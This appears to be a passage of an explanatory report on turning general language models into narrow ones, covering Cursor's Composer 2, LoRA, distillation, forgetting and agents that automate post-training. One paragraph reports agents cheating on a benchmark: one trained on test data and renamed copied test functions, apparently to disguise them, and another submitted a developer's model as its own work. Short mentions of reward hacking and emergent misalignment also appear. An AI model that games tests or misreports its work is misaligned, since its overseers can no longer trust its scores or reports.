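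For the reinforcement learning, Cursor built a working copy of its product. Each attempt ran on its own virtual machine, with the same tools that customers' models use, supported by a duplicate of the company's servers. People decided which kinds of task to include and in what proportion. Later in training they used harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by how many steps and tokens the model's attempts had taken. They also deliberately made the copy differ from the real product in some ways. For example, they made some tools reject sloppy commands so that the model would learn to be precise.

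The main reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor added other rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team watched for such behaviour and added rewards to correct it.

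Another penalty discouraged wasted effort:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q are numbers that the team chose. Each extra unit of effort adds a smaller penalty than the one before. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first three units add 2 points to the penalty and the next five add another 2. The model therefore learns to be quick with easy requests but can still work for a long time on hard ones. To write this formula, the team had to decide how much customers mind waiting.

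Cursor also built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions with coding agents. In its view, public tests mostly involve isolated bugs with unusually full descriptions, and their answers often leak into training data. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and its description is only 390 characters long. One task provides a short complaint about a failed job and server logs that contain irrelevant warnings. The job failed because of a fault in another tool that translates the code.

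The table gives percentage scores from Cursor's report. Where there are two figures, the first comes from Cursor's harness (the software in which the model runs) and the second from the model's developer. For Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, Cursor took the first figure from a public leaderboard instead.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
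| Kimi K2.5 (its base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 / – | 66.5 / 75.1 |

All of Composer 2's scores come from Cursor's own harness. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 25 points more than its base, Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, its advantage is almost 9 points using Cursor's figure for Kimi K2.5 and less than 1 point using Moonshot's. Composer 2 was trained in Cursor's harness and the other models weren't, so some of its gain probably comes from familiarity with the tools rather than better programming ability. Customers who use Cursor still benefit from that familiarity.

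GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored higher on all three tests, even in Cursor's harness. Cursor's stronger claim is that Composer 2 costs less for similar results, but it compared its own cost of running the model with other companies' prices, which include their profit. Newer general models have appeared since March 2026. OpenAI's page for GPT-5.6 quotes a tester who called that model one of the strongest they had tried on CursorBench. The quotation is advertising and includes no score, so it doesn't establish how specialised coding models now compare with frontier models.

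### The human work inside a general-purpose model

Composer 2 also inherited the work that had gone into Kimi K2.5. After pretraining a general-purpose model, developers employ people, often through specialist contractors, to supply more training material. Experts write good answers for the model to imitate. Raters choose the better of two answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices so that it can score millions more answers. For questions with no single right answer, experts write a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a medical conversation might give credit for asking about allergies. Another model can then apply the rubric without the expert.

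Agents also need environments, which are practice workplaces with files, tools and a way to grade the result. For *DAYJOB*, for example, Surge AI assembled 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files and grading rubrics. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met 95% of the rubric in 10.8% of its attempts. Surge sells human data to AI developers, so it has an interest in tests that models fail, but people still had to prepare the files and decide what good tax work looks like.

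Developers seldom publish what they pay for such material, so this is only a rough calculation. If a tax specialist takes 20 hours to prepare and check one assignment, at $100 an hour, 50 assignments cost $100,000. A set of 5,000, enough to train on as well as to test, costs $10 million. Doing the same for 50 professions would cost $500 million, about what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on the training run for Grok 4. The hours and the number of tasks are guesses, and either could be several times too high or too low.

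Software can do some of this preparation. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline in which AI agents turn research papers and existing tests into practice environments for other agents. The pipeline found 547 candidates, got 315 running, and kept 281 after discarding those that were unreliable or didn't separate strong models from weak ones. The agents saved their developers a lot of work, but they relied on datasets that earlier researchers had made.

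### Less human work, or work shared more widely?

Writing a prompt for a general-purpose model takes far less work than designing AlphaFold did. General-purpose models may still need as much human work in total as narrow systems, or more, but that work is spread over far more uses.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It compares four small base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with the versions their developers had finished for public release. On a weighted average of seven tests, from mathematics to health advice, the base models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% with solved examples in the prompt. The finished versions scored 51.1%. Pretraining alone therefore leaves a model far from useful at these tasks, and a good prompt makes up only part of the difference. The rest of the gain comes partly from the work of expert teams, who chose the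 data and methods and ran the many trials. Developers also use thousands of hours of chip time and may train a small model on a larger one's answers.

A general model saves human work when it is reused for many jobs. Suppose the shared human work on the model costs $500 million, as above, and fitting it to one company's job costs another $20,000 in prompts, software and checking. If building a narrow system for the same job costs $200,000 in staff time, the general model saves $180,000 per job and recovers its shared cost after about 2,800 jobs. A popular model has many more uses than that. Sharing saves little for a job that nobody else has, or one where fitting the general model takes almost as much work as building a narrow system.

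AlphaFold 2 complicates the comparison because it also depended on shared work, the Protein Data Bank. A general-purpose model draws on text that billions of people wrote without being asked to help train anything. For both kinds of system, counting only the developer's staff hours leaves out most of the human effort. The evidence suggests that general models reduce the work per use, but there is little sign that they reduce the total.

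### Choosing what people should label and check

A team with a narrow system can reduce its labelling through active learning. It labels a small random set of examples, trains a model on them, and runs the model on the rest. It then asks people to label the examples the model is least certain about, retrains, and repeats. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 scans and a radiologist needs two minutes to label each. Labelling them all takes about 3,300 hours. If 5,000 well-chosen scans are enough, the labelling takes about 167 hours.

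The method can go wrong in two ways. The uncertain examples include blurred or mislabelled scans that the model can learn nothing from. The model may also be confident and wrong about a whole group of patients, in which case their scans are never selected for labelling. The hospital therefore needs a separate, fully labelled random sample to measure accuracy. AlphaFold's designers instead trained the network on the predictions it was most certain of, without having anyone check them. This takes little human work but risks reinforcing confident mistakes.

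Once a system is in use, people can use the same confidence scores to decide what to review. AlphaFold 2 gives a score for every amino acid. Across 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a chain's average score and its true accuracy. A biologist can reasonably rely on high-scoring regions and save experiments for the rest, though some high-scoring regions will be wrong.

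Suppose a shop's chatbot gets 40 of its 1,000 daily answers wrong, and 30 of those mistakes are among the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. If staff check these 100 and catch every error, 10 wrong answers reach customers. If they catch two-thirds of the errors, 20 do. Reviewers who rarely disagree with a system tend to check less carefully, so 20 may be more realistic. Their corrections can also serve as new training examples, drawn from the kinds of cases the chatbot most often gets wrong.

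### Upkeep

A finished system gets worse if the world changes around it, which engineers call data drift. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or the right answers may change, as when a shop rewrites its returns policy. To notice the problem, someone usually has to label a fresh random sample every so often. If a chatbot looks up the returns policy on a web page, fixing it only requires updating the page, whereas a model that learned the policy through fine-tuning needs new examples and another round of training.

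People also have to keep the tests up to date. Cursor has revised CursorBench repeatedly because developers keep giving agents larger jobs, such as watching long experiments. The median task in the third version involves more than twice as much code as the median task in the first.

When a team switches to a better base model, it has to redo some of its earlier work. Labelled data, tests and practice environments should work with any base. Prompts and settings often need adjusting, and rewards that corrected one model's faults may be useless for the next. Some software is also specific to one type of base. Cursor, for example, wrote software to ensure that the training and serving copies of its model send each token to the same experts. A dense model isn't divided into experts, so it would not need this software. A team that expects to change its base every year therefore has good reason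 to work on data and tests before techniques for a particular model.

### AI agents that do the customisation

AI agents can now do some of this work themselves. Rank and colleagues gave agents a small base model, one H100 chip and 10 hours to raise the model's score on a target test. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training programs.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared a 4-billion-parameter model for a Python test. It found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove the test's problems from it. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, ran out of time after almost six hours. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file, and trained again with 30,000. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees plus up to $30 to rent the chip, which is less than an engineer would charge for an hour.

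In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% on the seven tests, against 51.1% for the developers' own versions. Rank and colleagues thought reaching about 30% would be fairly easy, since much of the early gain comes from teaching a base model to follow instructions and format its answers. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists later scores of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

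*TrainExplorer* also presents a system of several cooperating agents. With the open model GLM-5.2, this system scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in ordinary scaffolding. Ordinary agents tend to pick a familiar method and then adjust it, often changing several things at once. The new system first searches a library of over 300 research papers for candidate methods, then changes one component at a time to isolate the effect of each change. In trials on the smallest base model, it scored 37.8% with both features, 32.5% without the library and 34.2% without the rule of one change at a time.

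Gao and colleagues improved the agent's model instead of its scaffolding. They fine-tuned an open 35-billion-parameter model on 324 successful sessions from stronger models, and its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. They used a weaker chip than the official test requires and supplied many datasets in advance, so this score isn't exactly comparable with the others.

Results varied widely between the tasks behind these averages. In function calling, one of the seven tests, a model must write a correctly formed command for another program. An agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, while Google's own finished version scored 67%. The agent needed the model to do only this task, whereas Google needed it to do many. The *TrainExplorer* system also beat the developers' versions on function calling, by 92% to 85% across the four models, but it scored lower than they did on competition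 mathematics (11% to 29%) and creative writing (35% to 70%).

Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues used another model to look for violations, and in one set of runs it raised 23 flags for training on test data. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case it changed the names of functions in copied test problems, apparently to disguise them. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts, submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. A company that lets an agent customise its models saves engineers' time but therefore needs someone to check how the agent got its score.

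These experiments also start at a point that many real projects take months to reach, because the agents receive a test with a clear score. Cursor had to decide what good programming help was, collect examples of it, and build a test to measure it. The agents don't have to make such decisions, so a high score in *PostTrainBench* isn't evidence that they could make them well.

### Demand for customised models

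Companies are willing to pay for help with this work. Help Net Security's *Palo Alto Networks to acquire Applied Compute for $4.5 billion* reports that in November 2026 Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, agreed to buy Applied Compute, which trains and runs open models for businesses. Palo Alto Networks expects a large share of companies to use open models tuned to their own data, alongside closed ones from frontier developers.

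The deal is weaker evidence of demand than its price suggests. Palo Alto Networks is paying entirely in shares, and the deal hadn't closed when the companies announced it. The forecast comes from a company that intends to sell the service, and the announcement gives no revenue, customer numbers or measured results. Some of the price is also for staff, since Applied Compute's researchers are to train Palo Alto Networks' own models and Yash Patil, Applied Compute's chief executive, will become the buyer's co-chief AI officer.

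## How is a general model turned into a narrow one?

Companies usually customise a model for a client by training it further. They can adjust all its parameters or add a few new ones, and train it on finished answers, scores or the outputs of another model. These choices affect how much memory, computation and data the training needs, and how much of its other ability the model keeps.

### Full fine-tuning

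In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. A hospital might give the model a radiologist's findings and the summary the radiologist wrote from them. For each token of the summary, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.05 gives 3.0. The training algorithm then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It uses the gradient to move every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

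This takes much more memory than running the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes when it is only answering questions. During training, the chips also hold a gradient for each parameter and, with the popular Adam algorithm, two running averages of past gradients. At 4 bytes each, these add 96 gigabytes. The total is 112 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the hospital would have to spread its 27 minutes of chip time over at least two chips. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by an AI company that promotes fine-tuning, estimates that full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

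A model with billions of parameters can also memorise a small dataset, which engineers call overfitting. Its loss on the training examples keeps falling while its loss on new ones rises. To detect this, developers keep some examples out of training, and they stop training when the loss on those examples starts to rise.

### LoRA

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. For each such matrix W, which stays fixed, LoRA uses

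W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is their rank and α is a fixed scaling number. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Their product is as large as W, but it can only combine 16 patterns of change, so LoRA can't adjust each entry of W independently. B starts at zero, which means that the model behaves exactly as before until training begins.

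*LoRA* (2021), which proposed the method, reports that it cut the number of trained parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of 3. The remaining trained parameters, about 17.5 million, take up 35 megabytes at 2 bytes each, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of GPT-3. A company can therefore keep one base model in memory and a small set of added matrices for each customer. It can also add BA into W permanently after training, so the model runs at its original speed.

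LoRA reduces the arithmetic of training by only about a third, which is a smaller saving than it makes in memory. At rank 16, training with the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 33.9 million multiplications per token instead of 50.3 million. The thin matrices add very little to that total.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. Low ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because the added matrices had reached their capacity. A rough calculation shows where this might happen. Rank 1 adds about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so rank 16 adds about 48 million. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and text typically contains about 1 bit per token that the model can't already predict.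 Rank 16 could therefore store the new information in about 100 million tokens, ten times the size of the hospital's dataset. This estimate is only good to an order of magnitude, since a model can learn a task without memorising its examples.

Results also depend on which matrices get an addition. Thinking Machines notes that the 2021 paper recommended changing only the attention matrices. In Thinking Machines' own tests, changing the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention steps and hold most of the parameters, worked much better, even with the same number of trained parameters.

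Comparisons between LoRA and other methods often depend on the learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and has no adequate explanation for the difference. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two methods on judging whether prompts are safe, using rates chosen in advance. Over 15 runs each, full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But both rates were four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA's loss was larger than the 2-point gap between the methods. A team that tries LoRA once, at a rate copied from another project, could easily conclude that it needs full fine-tuning when a better rate would be enough.

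The same problem affects claims about improved versions of LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that plain LoRA and its variants perform about equally once each has a well-chosen learning rate. One variant, PiSSA, scored at most 16.1% when the researchers adjusted only the batch size (how many examples the model sees before each update), and about 20.6% when they adjusted the learning rate.

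Changing the rank can also make a good learning rate a bad one, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026). How much the best rate changes depends on how developers scale and initialise the matrices. With the α ÷ r scaling above, Thinking Machines found that it changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The 2026 paper describes a setup in which LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same best rate, so a team could search for it with LoRA, using less compute, and then train the whole model once.

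In *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce*, Licardo and Tanković (2025) used LoRA and a small dataset to build a shopping assistant. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama to turn requests in English, Croatian and Spanish into commands for a shopping cart. For example, "Can you delet 12 lip balms for me?" becomes an instruction with an action, a product and a quantity. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves more memory by storing the frozen parameters in 4 bits instead of 16. To create the data, a script chose the commands, and GPT-4.1 then wrote 3,000 matching requests, including typos and slang.

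Accuracy rose from 82% to 99%, compared with 100% for GPT-4.1 with a few examples in its prompt. The test had only 100 requests, written in the same way as the training data, so real customers might be harder to understand. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest general model in that series, also scored 99% without any fine-tuning. Licardo and Tanković then compressed their finished model to run on an ordinary processor. It still scored 99% at 5 bits per parameter, but only 89% at 4 bits and 60% at 3 bits.

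### Reinforcement learning on a scored task

Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of good answers if developers can score the model's own. In the version that Thinking Machines used, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a program checks each one. For example, if 8 of 32 answers to an algebra problem are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. Each right answer is therefore 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences.

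This saves much writing, because a mathematics problem with a known result is enough. But the model learns little from each attempt. A fine-tuning example can teach it something at every token, whereas an attempt with a single right-or-wrong score provides at most about one bit, even if it is thousands of tokens long. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. LoRA had room for that even at rank 1, and on two sets of mathematics problems rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. A program could check the answers to all these tasks, so other kinds of reward might need more capacity.

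If all 32 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a base model that already succeeds some of the time, which makes general pretraining useful even for a very narrow task. The model can also learn to raise its score without doing the job well, so Cursor had to add rewards and penalties while training Composer 2.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers who can see the teacher's probabilities train the student to match them. For a single token, the loss is

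L = −Σ p(x) × log s(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the teacher gives to token x, s(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three possible words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.887. Of this, 0.802 is the teacher's own uncertainty, or entropy, which the student can't reduce. The remaining 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It falls to zero when they match.

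Developers can often see only the teacher's text, so they collect many of its answers and fine-tune the student on them, which minimises the same loss on average. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with both the answers and the reasoning that led to them.

Distillation saves people from writing answers and, like pruning, can produce a smaller model. The teacher model's mistakes also go into the training data, so developers try to filter them out. Tu and colleagues started with a collection of about 3 million chemistry questions and ended up with 360,000 worked answers that had the right result and complete reasoning. They could filter this way because the collection included the correct results, which many companies' own data lack.

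### What the model forgets

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, because the same parameters serve many purposes. Engineers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. Tu and colleagues measured this loss by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a general model, separately on chemistry, physics and translation between English and eight languages with little available text. They then gave each version five tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming. Besides full fine-tuning and LoRA, they tried updating only 20 of the model's layers. The table shows average scores for chemistry and translation.

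| Method | Chemistry task | General tests after chemistry | Translation task | General tests after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.3 | 42.2 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.7 | 33.6 | 35.9 | 6.9 |
| LoRA | 28.6 | 42.7 | 20.5 | 41.4 |
| Selected layers only | 29.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 | 39.1 |

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best result on the chemistry task, but the model could hardly do the general tests after full fine-tuning on translation. LoRA protected general ability in both cases, but the model learned much less chemistry and got worse at translation.

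Tu and colleagues used the same settings for all three methods, apart from those specific to LoRA and layer selection. If the best learning rate for LoRA is ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines found, a shared rate is probably wrong for at least one of the methods. The table is good evidence that fine-tuning can destroy general ability, but weaker evidence about how LoRA and full fine-tuning would compare with the best settings for each.

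Some of what looks like forgetting may also be a change in how the model answers. The training data contained questions and answers without any reasoning, and a model that has learned to answer immediately will do badly on hard mathematics even if it retains the mathematical knowledge. After full fine-tuning on chemistry, the model produced complete reasoning in only 9% of its attempts, down from 88%, and this reasoning averaged 233 words instead of about 2,500.

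Narrow training can damage abilities close to the task, as well as those a company may not need, such as programming. Full fine-tuning on translation cut the model's score on reasoning in the same eight languages from 45.0 to 23.9. Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated topics. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples in one area also behaves harmfully in others.

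Developers can limit forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss that grows as the model moves away from the original. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models, multiplied by a weight. When Tu and colleagues raised the weight from 0.05 to 0.5, the chemistry score fell from 39.4 to 22.4 and the general score rose from 30.0 to 36.1. Developers can thus use the weight to choose how much task performance to give up for general ability. They also commonly use replay, which means mixing some general data back into the fine-tuning.

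### Adding domain data from the start

Developers usually save their specialised data for the end of training. In March 2026, a team at a company that sells data curation published experiments in which it mixed the same data into pretraining as well, a method it called specialised pretraining.

The team pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, mostly from the web. It also had 300 million tokens of data in each of three domains: chemistry, symbolic music notation and mathematical proofs. For one set of models, the team used the domain data only in fine-tuning. For the others, it also used the domain data for up to 5% of the pretraining tokens. At 5%, the team repeated the domain data about 33 times before fine-tuning. It searched for the best fine-tuning settings for every model and stopped fine-tuning when the loss on unseen domain text began to rise.

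Early mixing lowered the final loss slightly in all three domains, but reaching the same loss without it took considerably more pretraining.

| Domain | Reduction in loss | Pretraining tokens saved | Share of the gap to a 3-billion model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |

The last column compares the small model with a 3-billion-parameter model that had the same amount of general pretraining but was trained on the domain data only during fine-tuning. The small model did better on proofs. Early mixing also improved accuracy on multiple-choice tests by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music theory, and the models lost less of their general knowledge.

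The team attributes the gains to less overfitting. During pretraining, the domain text is mixed with general text, which makes it harder to memorise. In fine-tuning, the model trains only on domain text, and it began to overfit after about five passes. A model that had already trained on the music data 33 times in pretraining still overfitted less in fine-tuning than one that had never trained on it. Replay, which mixes general text into fine-tuning, also helped, but less than mixing domain text into pretraining.

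There is a limit to how often developers can repeat the same data. The team described the loss on unseen domain text as the sum of two curves:

test loss = training loss + gap between test and training loss

As pretraining goes on, the training loss falls towards a floor and the gap between it and the test loss grows. When the mixture contains little domain data, the fall in training loss outweighs the growing gap for a long time. With 10% domain data, the model learned fastest at first, but its test loss started to rise after about 70 billion tokens, as the team had predicted from runs with 5% or less. For pretraining runs longer than about 240 billion tokens, 2% was best. With only 3 million or 30 million domain tokens, mixing them in early could do more harm than good if pretraining was long. For the 30-million set, it was better to add the data during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining.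 The hospital's 10 million tokens fall between these two sizes, so it has little reason to pretrain its own model.

Pretraining a small specialised model costs more than fine-tuning a free 3-billion-parameter general model, but the small model is cheaper to run. The team estimates that the total costs are equal after about 1 trillion tokens of use. Counting only FLOP, the break-even point is 300 billion tokens, calculated as 3 × D × N_s ÷ (N_g − N_s), where D is the number of pretraining tokens and N_s and N_g are the parameter counts of the specialised and general models. Only a company with a very large number of users could recover the extra cost of pretraining.

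The team's employer benefits if developers pay more attention to their data. The comparison also favours early mixing because the 3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on only 200 billion tokens. Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, note that developers now train many models with under 7 billion parameters on 4 to 30 trillion tokens, 20 to 150 times as many. A model that is free to download is therefore likely to be much stronger than the one in the experiment. The results are more useful to developers who plan to pretrain a model anyway and have a large collection of unusual data.

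### When to branch into specialists

A developer who wants models for several domains has to decide how long to train them together. Seto and colleagues at Apple call their answer split model training. They use software to sort a large collection of web text into 16 groups by meaning, and train one model on all of it. They then train 16 copies of that model further, each on a single group. When someone asks a question, a router sends it to the copy trained on the group most similar to the question.

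If the shared stage uses D tokens and each of the 16 copies then trains on D′, the total is D + 16 × D′ tokens. Since a token used after the split helps only one domain instead of all 16, splitting becomes worthwhile when that token lowers its domain's loss more than 16 times as much as a shared token would.

To find that point without training hundreds of large models, Seto and colleagues fitted a formula to smaller ones:

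L = E₀ + E_Δ + A ÷ (D′^a + c × D^b) + B ÷ N^k

L is the loss in one domain and N is the number of parameters. The fraction containing A shrinks as the model trains on more data, and c sets how much the shared tokens count. E_Δ is the extra loss a small model has when it must learn every domain at once, and it shrinks with more parameters or more specialised training. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. With constants fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, the formula predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012.

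For the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a budget of 720 billion tokens, it was best to split the model into separate copies after 340 billion tokens of shared training, which left about 24 billion for each copy. The same compute allowed the 2.7-billion-parameter model about 350 billion tokens, and the best split came after 220 billion. Larger models should spend a larger share of the budget on shared training, probably because they have room for more domains. Copies with no shared training did much worse, except among the smallest models.

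Split models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher on eight question-answering tests than single models of the same size trained with the same total compute. The split models with 2.7 billion parameters each also beat a single 6.7-billion-parameter model, by only 0.6 points but with less than half the compute per answer. A company that wants all 16 domains has to store 43 billion parameters instead of 6.7 billion, while a company that wants one domain needs to store only one 2.7-billion-parameter model.

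These results are compatible with the case for mixing in domain data early. The shared stage already contains text from all 16 groups, so every copy has trained on text from its domain before it specialises. Each group also contains billions of tokens, far more than most organisations have.

### From specialists back to a general model

Narrow training can also be a step in building a general model. Developers copy a base model, train each copy in a different domain, and distil these specialists into one model. Tu and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni as recent examples. Developers can give each specialist the data and rewards that suit its subject, and customers still get a single model.

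The distillation itself needs little compute. Generating a million worked answers of 2,500 tokens each with 8-billion-parameter specialists takes 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, and training a model of the same size on them takes 1.2×10²⁰. The total is about 0.02% of the compute used to pretrain the smallest Llama 3. Training the specialists can take much more compute, especially with reinforcement learning.

Tu and colleagues found that distillation passed on a specialist's forgetting as well as its skill, even though the student started from its own undamaged parameters and received only text. They distilled nine specialists, three in each subject, into fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, using the same amount of data and the same settings within each comparison. The students' scores closely followed the specialists', with a rank correlation of 0.96 over 27 pairs. The fully fine-tuned chemistry specialist scored 33.6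 on the general tests, and its student only 25.2. A similar pattern appeared when the specialist came from a different family of models.

Checking the final answers didn't prevent this, because the reasoning behind them still reflected the specialist's habits. A team that plans to distil its specialists therefore has a reason to limit their forgetting, even if nobody will use them directly. However, each student in these experiments had only one teacher. A model taught by specialists in several subjects might learn from one what another has forgotten.

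### Teaching a model new facts

Once a narrow system is in use, its owner may need to change what it knows. Zhao and Zhu (2026) found in *Specialists Learn Faster* that the order in which a model sees facts during pretraining affects how easily it learns new ones. Their "specialists" are models that learned facts in date order and know the most recent ones best. Their "generalists" saw the same facts in random order and know every period fairly well. Neither kind specialises in a subject, so the results don't show whether a model fine-tuned on radiology would learn new radiology faster.

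One study trained models of 110 million to 682 million parameters on invented biographies of at least 25,000 people, with details such as employers that change over the years. It then used LoRA to correct a fact or add a new person. The specialists needed 27 to 58% fewer training steps for this than the generalists. In the largest models, when the biographies had no dates, replacing an old fact took 49 steps for a specialist and 118 for a generalist.

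Zhao and Zhu explain the difference with a formula:

steps ≈ gap ÷ (learning rate × A × gradient)

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to the old fact and the new one. If it assigns 0.9 to the old employer and 0.001 to the new one, the gap is 6.8. The gradient is the combined size of the first adjustments that training would make, and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. Specialists had gradients about 2.5 times as large on average, so they closed the gap faster even when it was slightly wider.

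The drawback is that specialists forget earlier years. Zhao and Zhu avoided this by shuffling the older facts and keeping only the recent ones in date order. The resulting model retained the older facts and needed 16 to 44% fewer steps for an update than one trained on fully shuffled facts. They also briefly trained Google's Gemma-2-9B further on facts arranged this way. Its accuracy on current facts rose from 42% to 98%, and the original model needed 1.3 times as many steps for later corrections.

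## When does a narrow skill need broad training?

Fine-tuning, distillation and pruning all start from a general model. A developer with plenty of data about one domain might prefer to train a model from scratch on that data alone. This can fail because there isn't enough data, but Michaud and colleagues found a task on which it fails even when a computer can generate unlimited examples.

### Learning a hard task from its parts

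The task uses strings of bits (0s and 1s). Suppose subtask A is to determine whether the first three bits have an odd sum, and subtask B is to do the same for the next three. For the string 101100, the answer to A is no, because the sum is 2, and the answer to B is yes, because the sum is 1. A combined task is to determine whether all six bits have an odd sum, and here they do. Extra bits before these six act as switches that select the subtask, and turning on both selects the combined task. The network has to work out which bits matter from examples and their answers.

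A network that can do A and B needs only one more step to do the combined task, because the combined answer is yes exactly when one of the two answers is yes and the other is no. Learning from the combined task alone is much harder. Even if a network uses five of the six bits, it does no better than guessing, because the sixth can always reverse the answer. Training works by small improvements, and a partly right solution to this task doesn't improve the results.

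The actual experiment had four subtasks of four bits each, scattered among 64 bits, and a combined task over all 16. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on equal numbers of examples of the five tasks. Within 2 billion examples, 27 learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though every example was of that task instead of one in five. There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Networks don't try the choices one at a time, but the numbers give some idea of how much easier the subtasks are.

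Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer of the network learns the subtasks and the second combines their answers. As evidence, networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task much faster than networks with one, even with the same number of parameters. But networks with one hidden layer, which have no later layer to combine the answers, also learned faster with the subtasks than without them. The subtasks may therefore also help in another way, perhaps by showing which 16 bits matter.

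When skills are unrelated, broad training instead slows the learning of each one. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, analysed an earlier version of the task in which no skill is part of another. In their model, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its share of the training data. In one experiment with five skills, the rarest made up about 4.5% of the examples. By their formula, a network trained on that skill alone would learn it about 22 times sooner. After they fitted the formula to the learning of a single skill, it predicted fairly well when a real network would learn the others.

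Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know whether real tasks show effects as strong. Their "broad" data were also narrow by ordinary standards, consisting of one task and its four parts. A company that builds a coding model could do something similar by adding simple programs and logic exercises to its data, and the experiment gives no reason to add unrelated text such as recipes. But nobody has a full list of the simpler skills that make up good programming. A broad collection of text probably covers many of them, so a developer who trains on it doesn't need to know what they are.

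### Where data from one domain are enough

Michaud and colleagues concede that some systems, such as driving networks, need only data from their own domain. In *Multimodality as Supervision*, Singh, Garjani and colleagues (2026) went further and limited most of the training data to the place where the model would work. They point out that a household robot may never leave the house, in which case it doesn't need to recognise the furniture in other homes.

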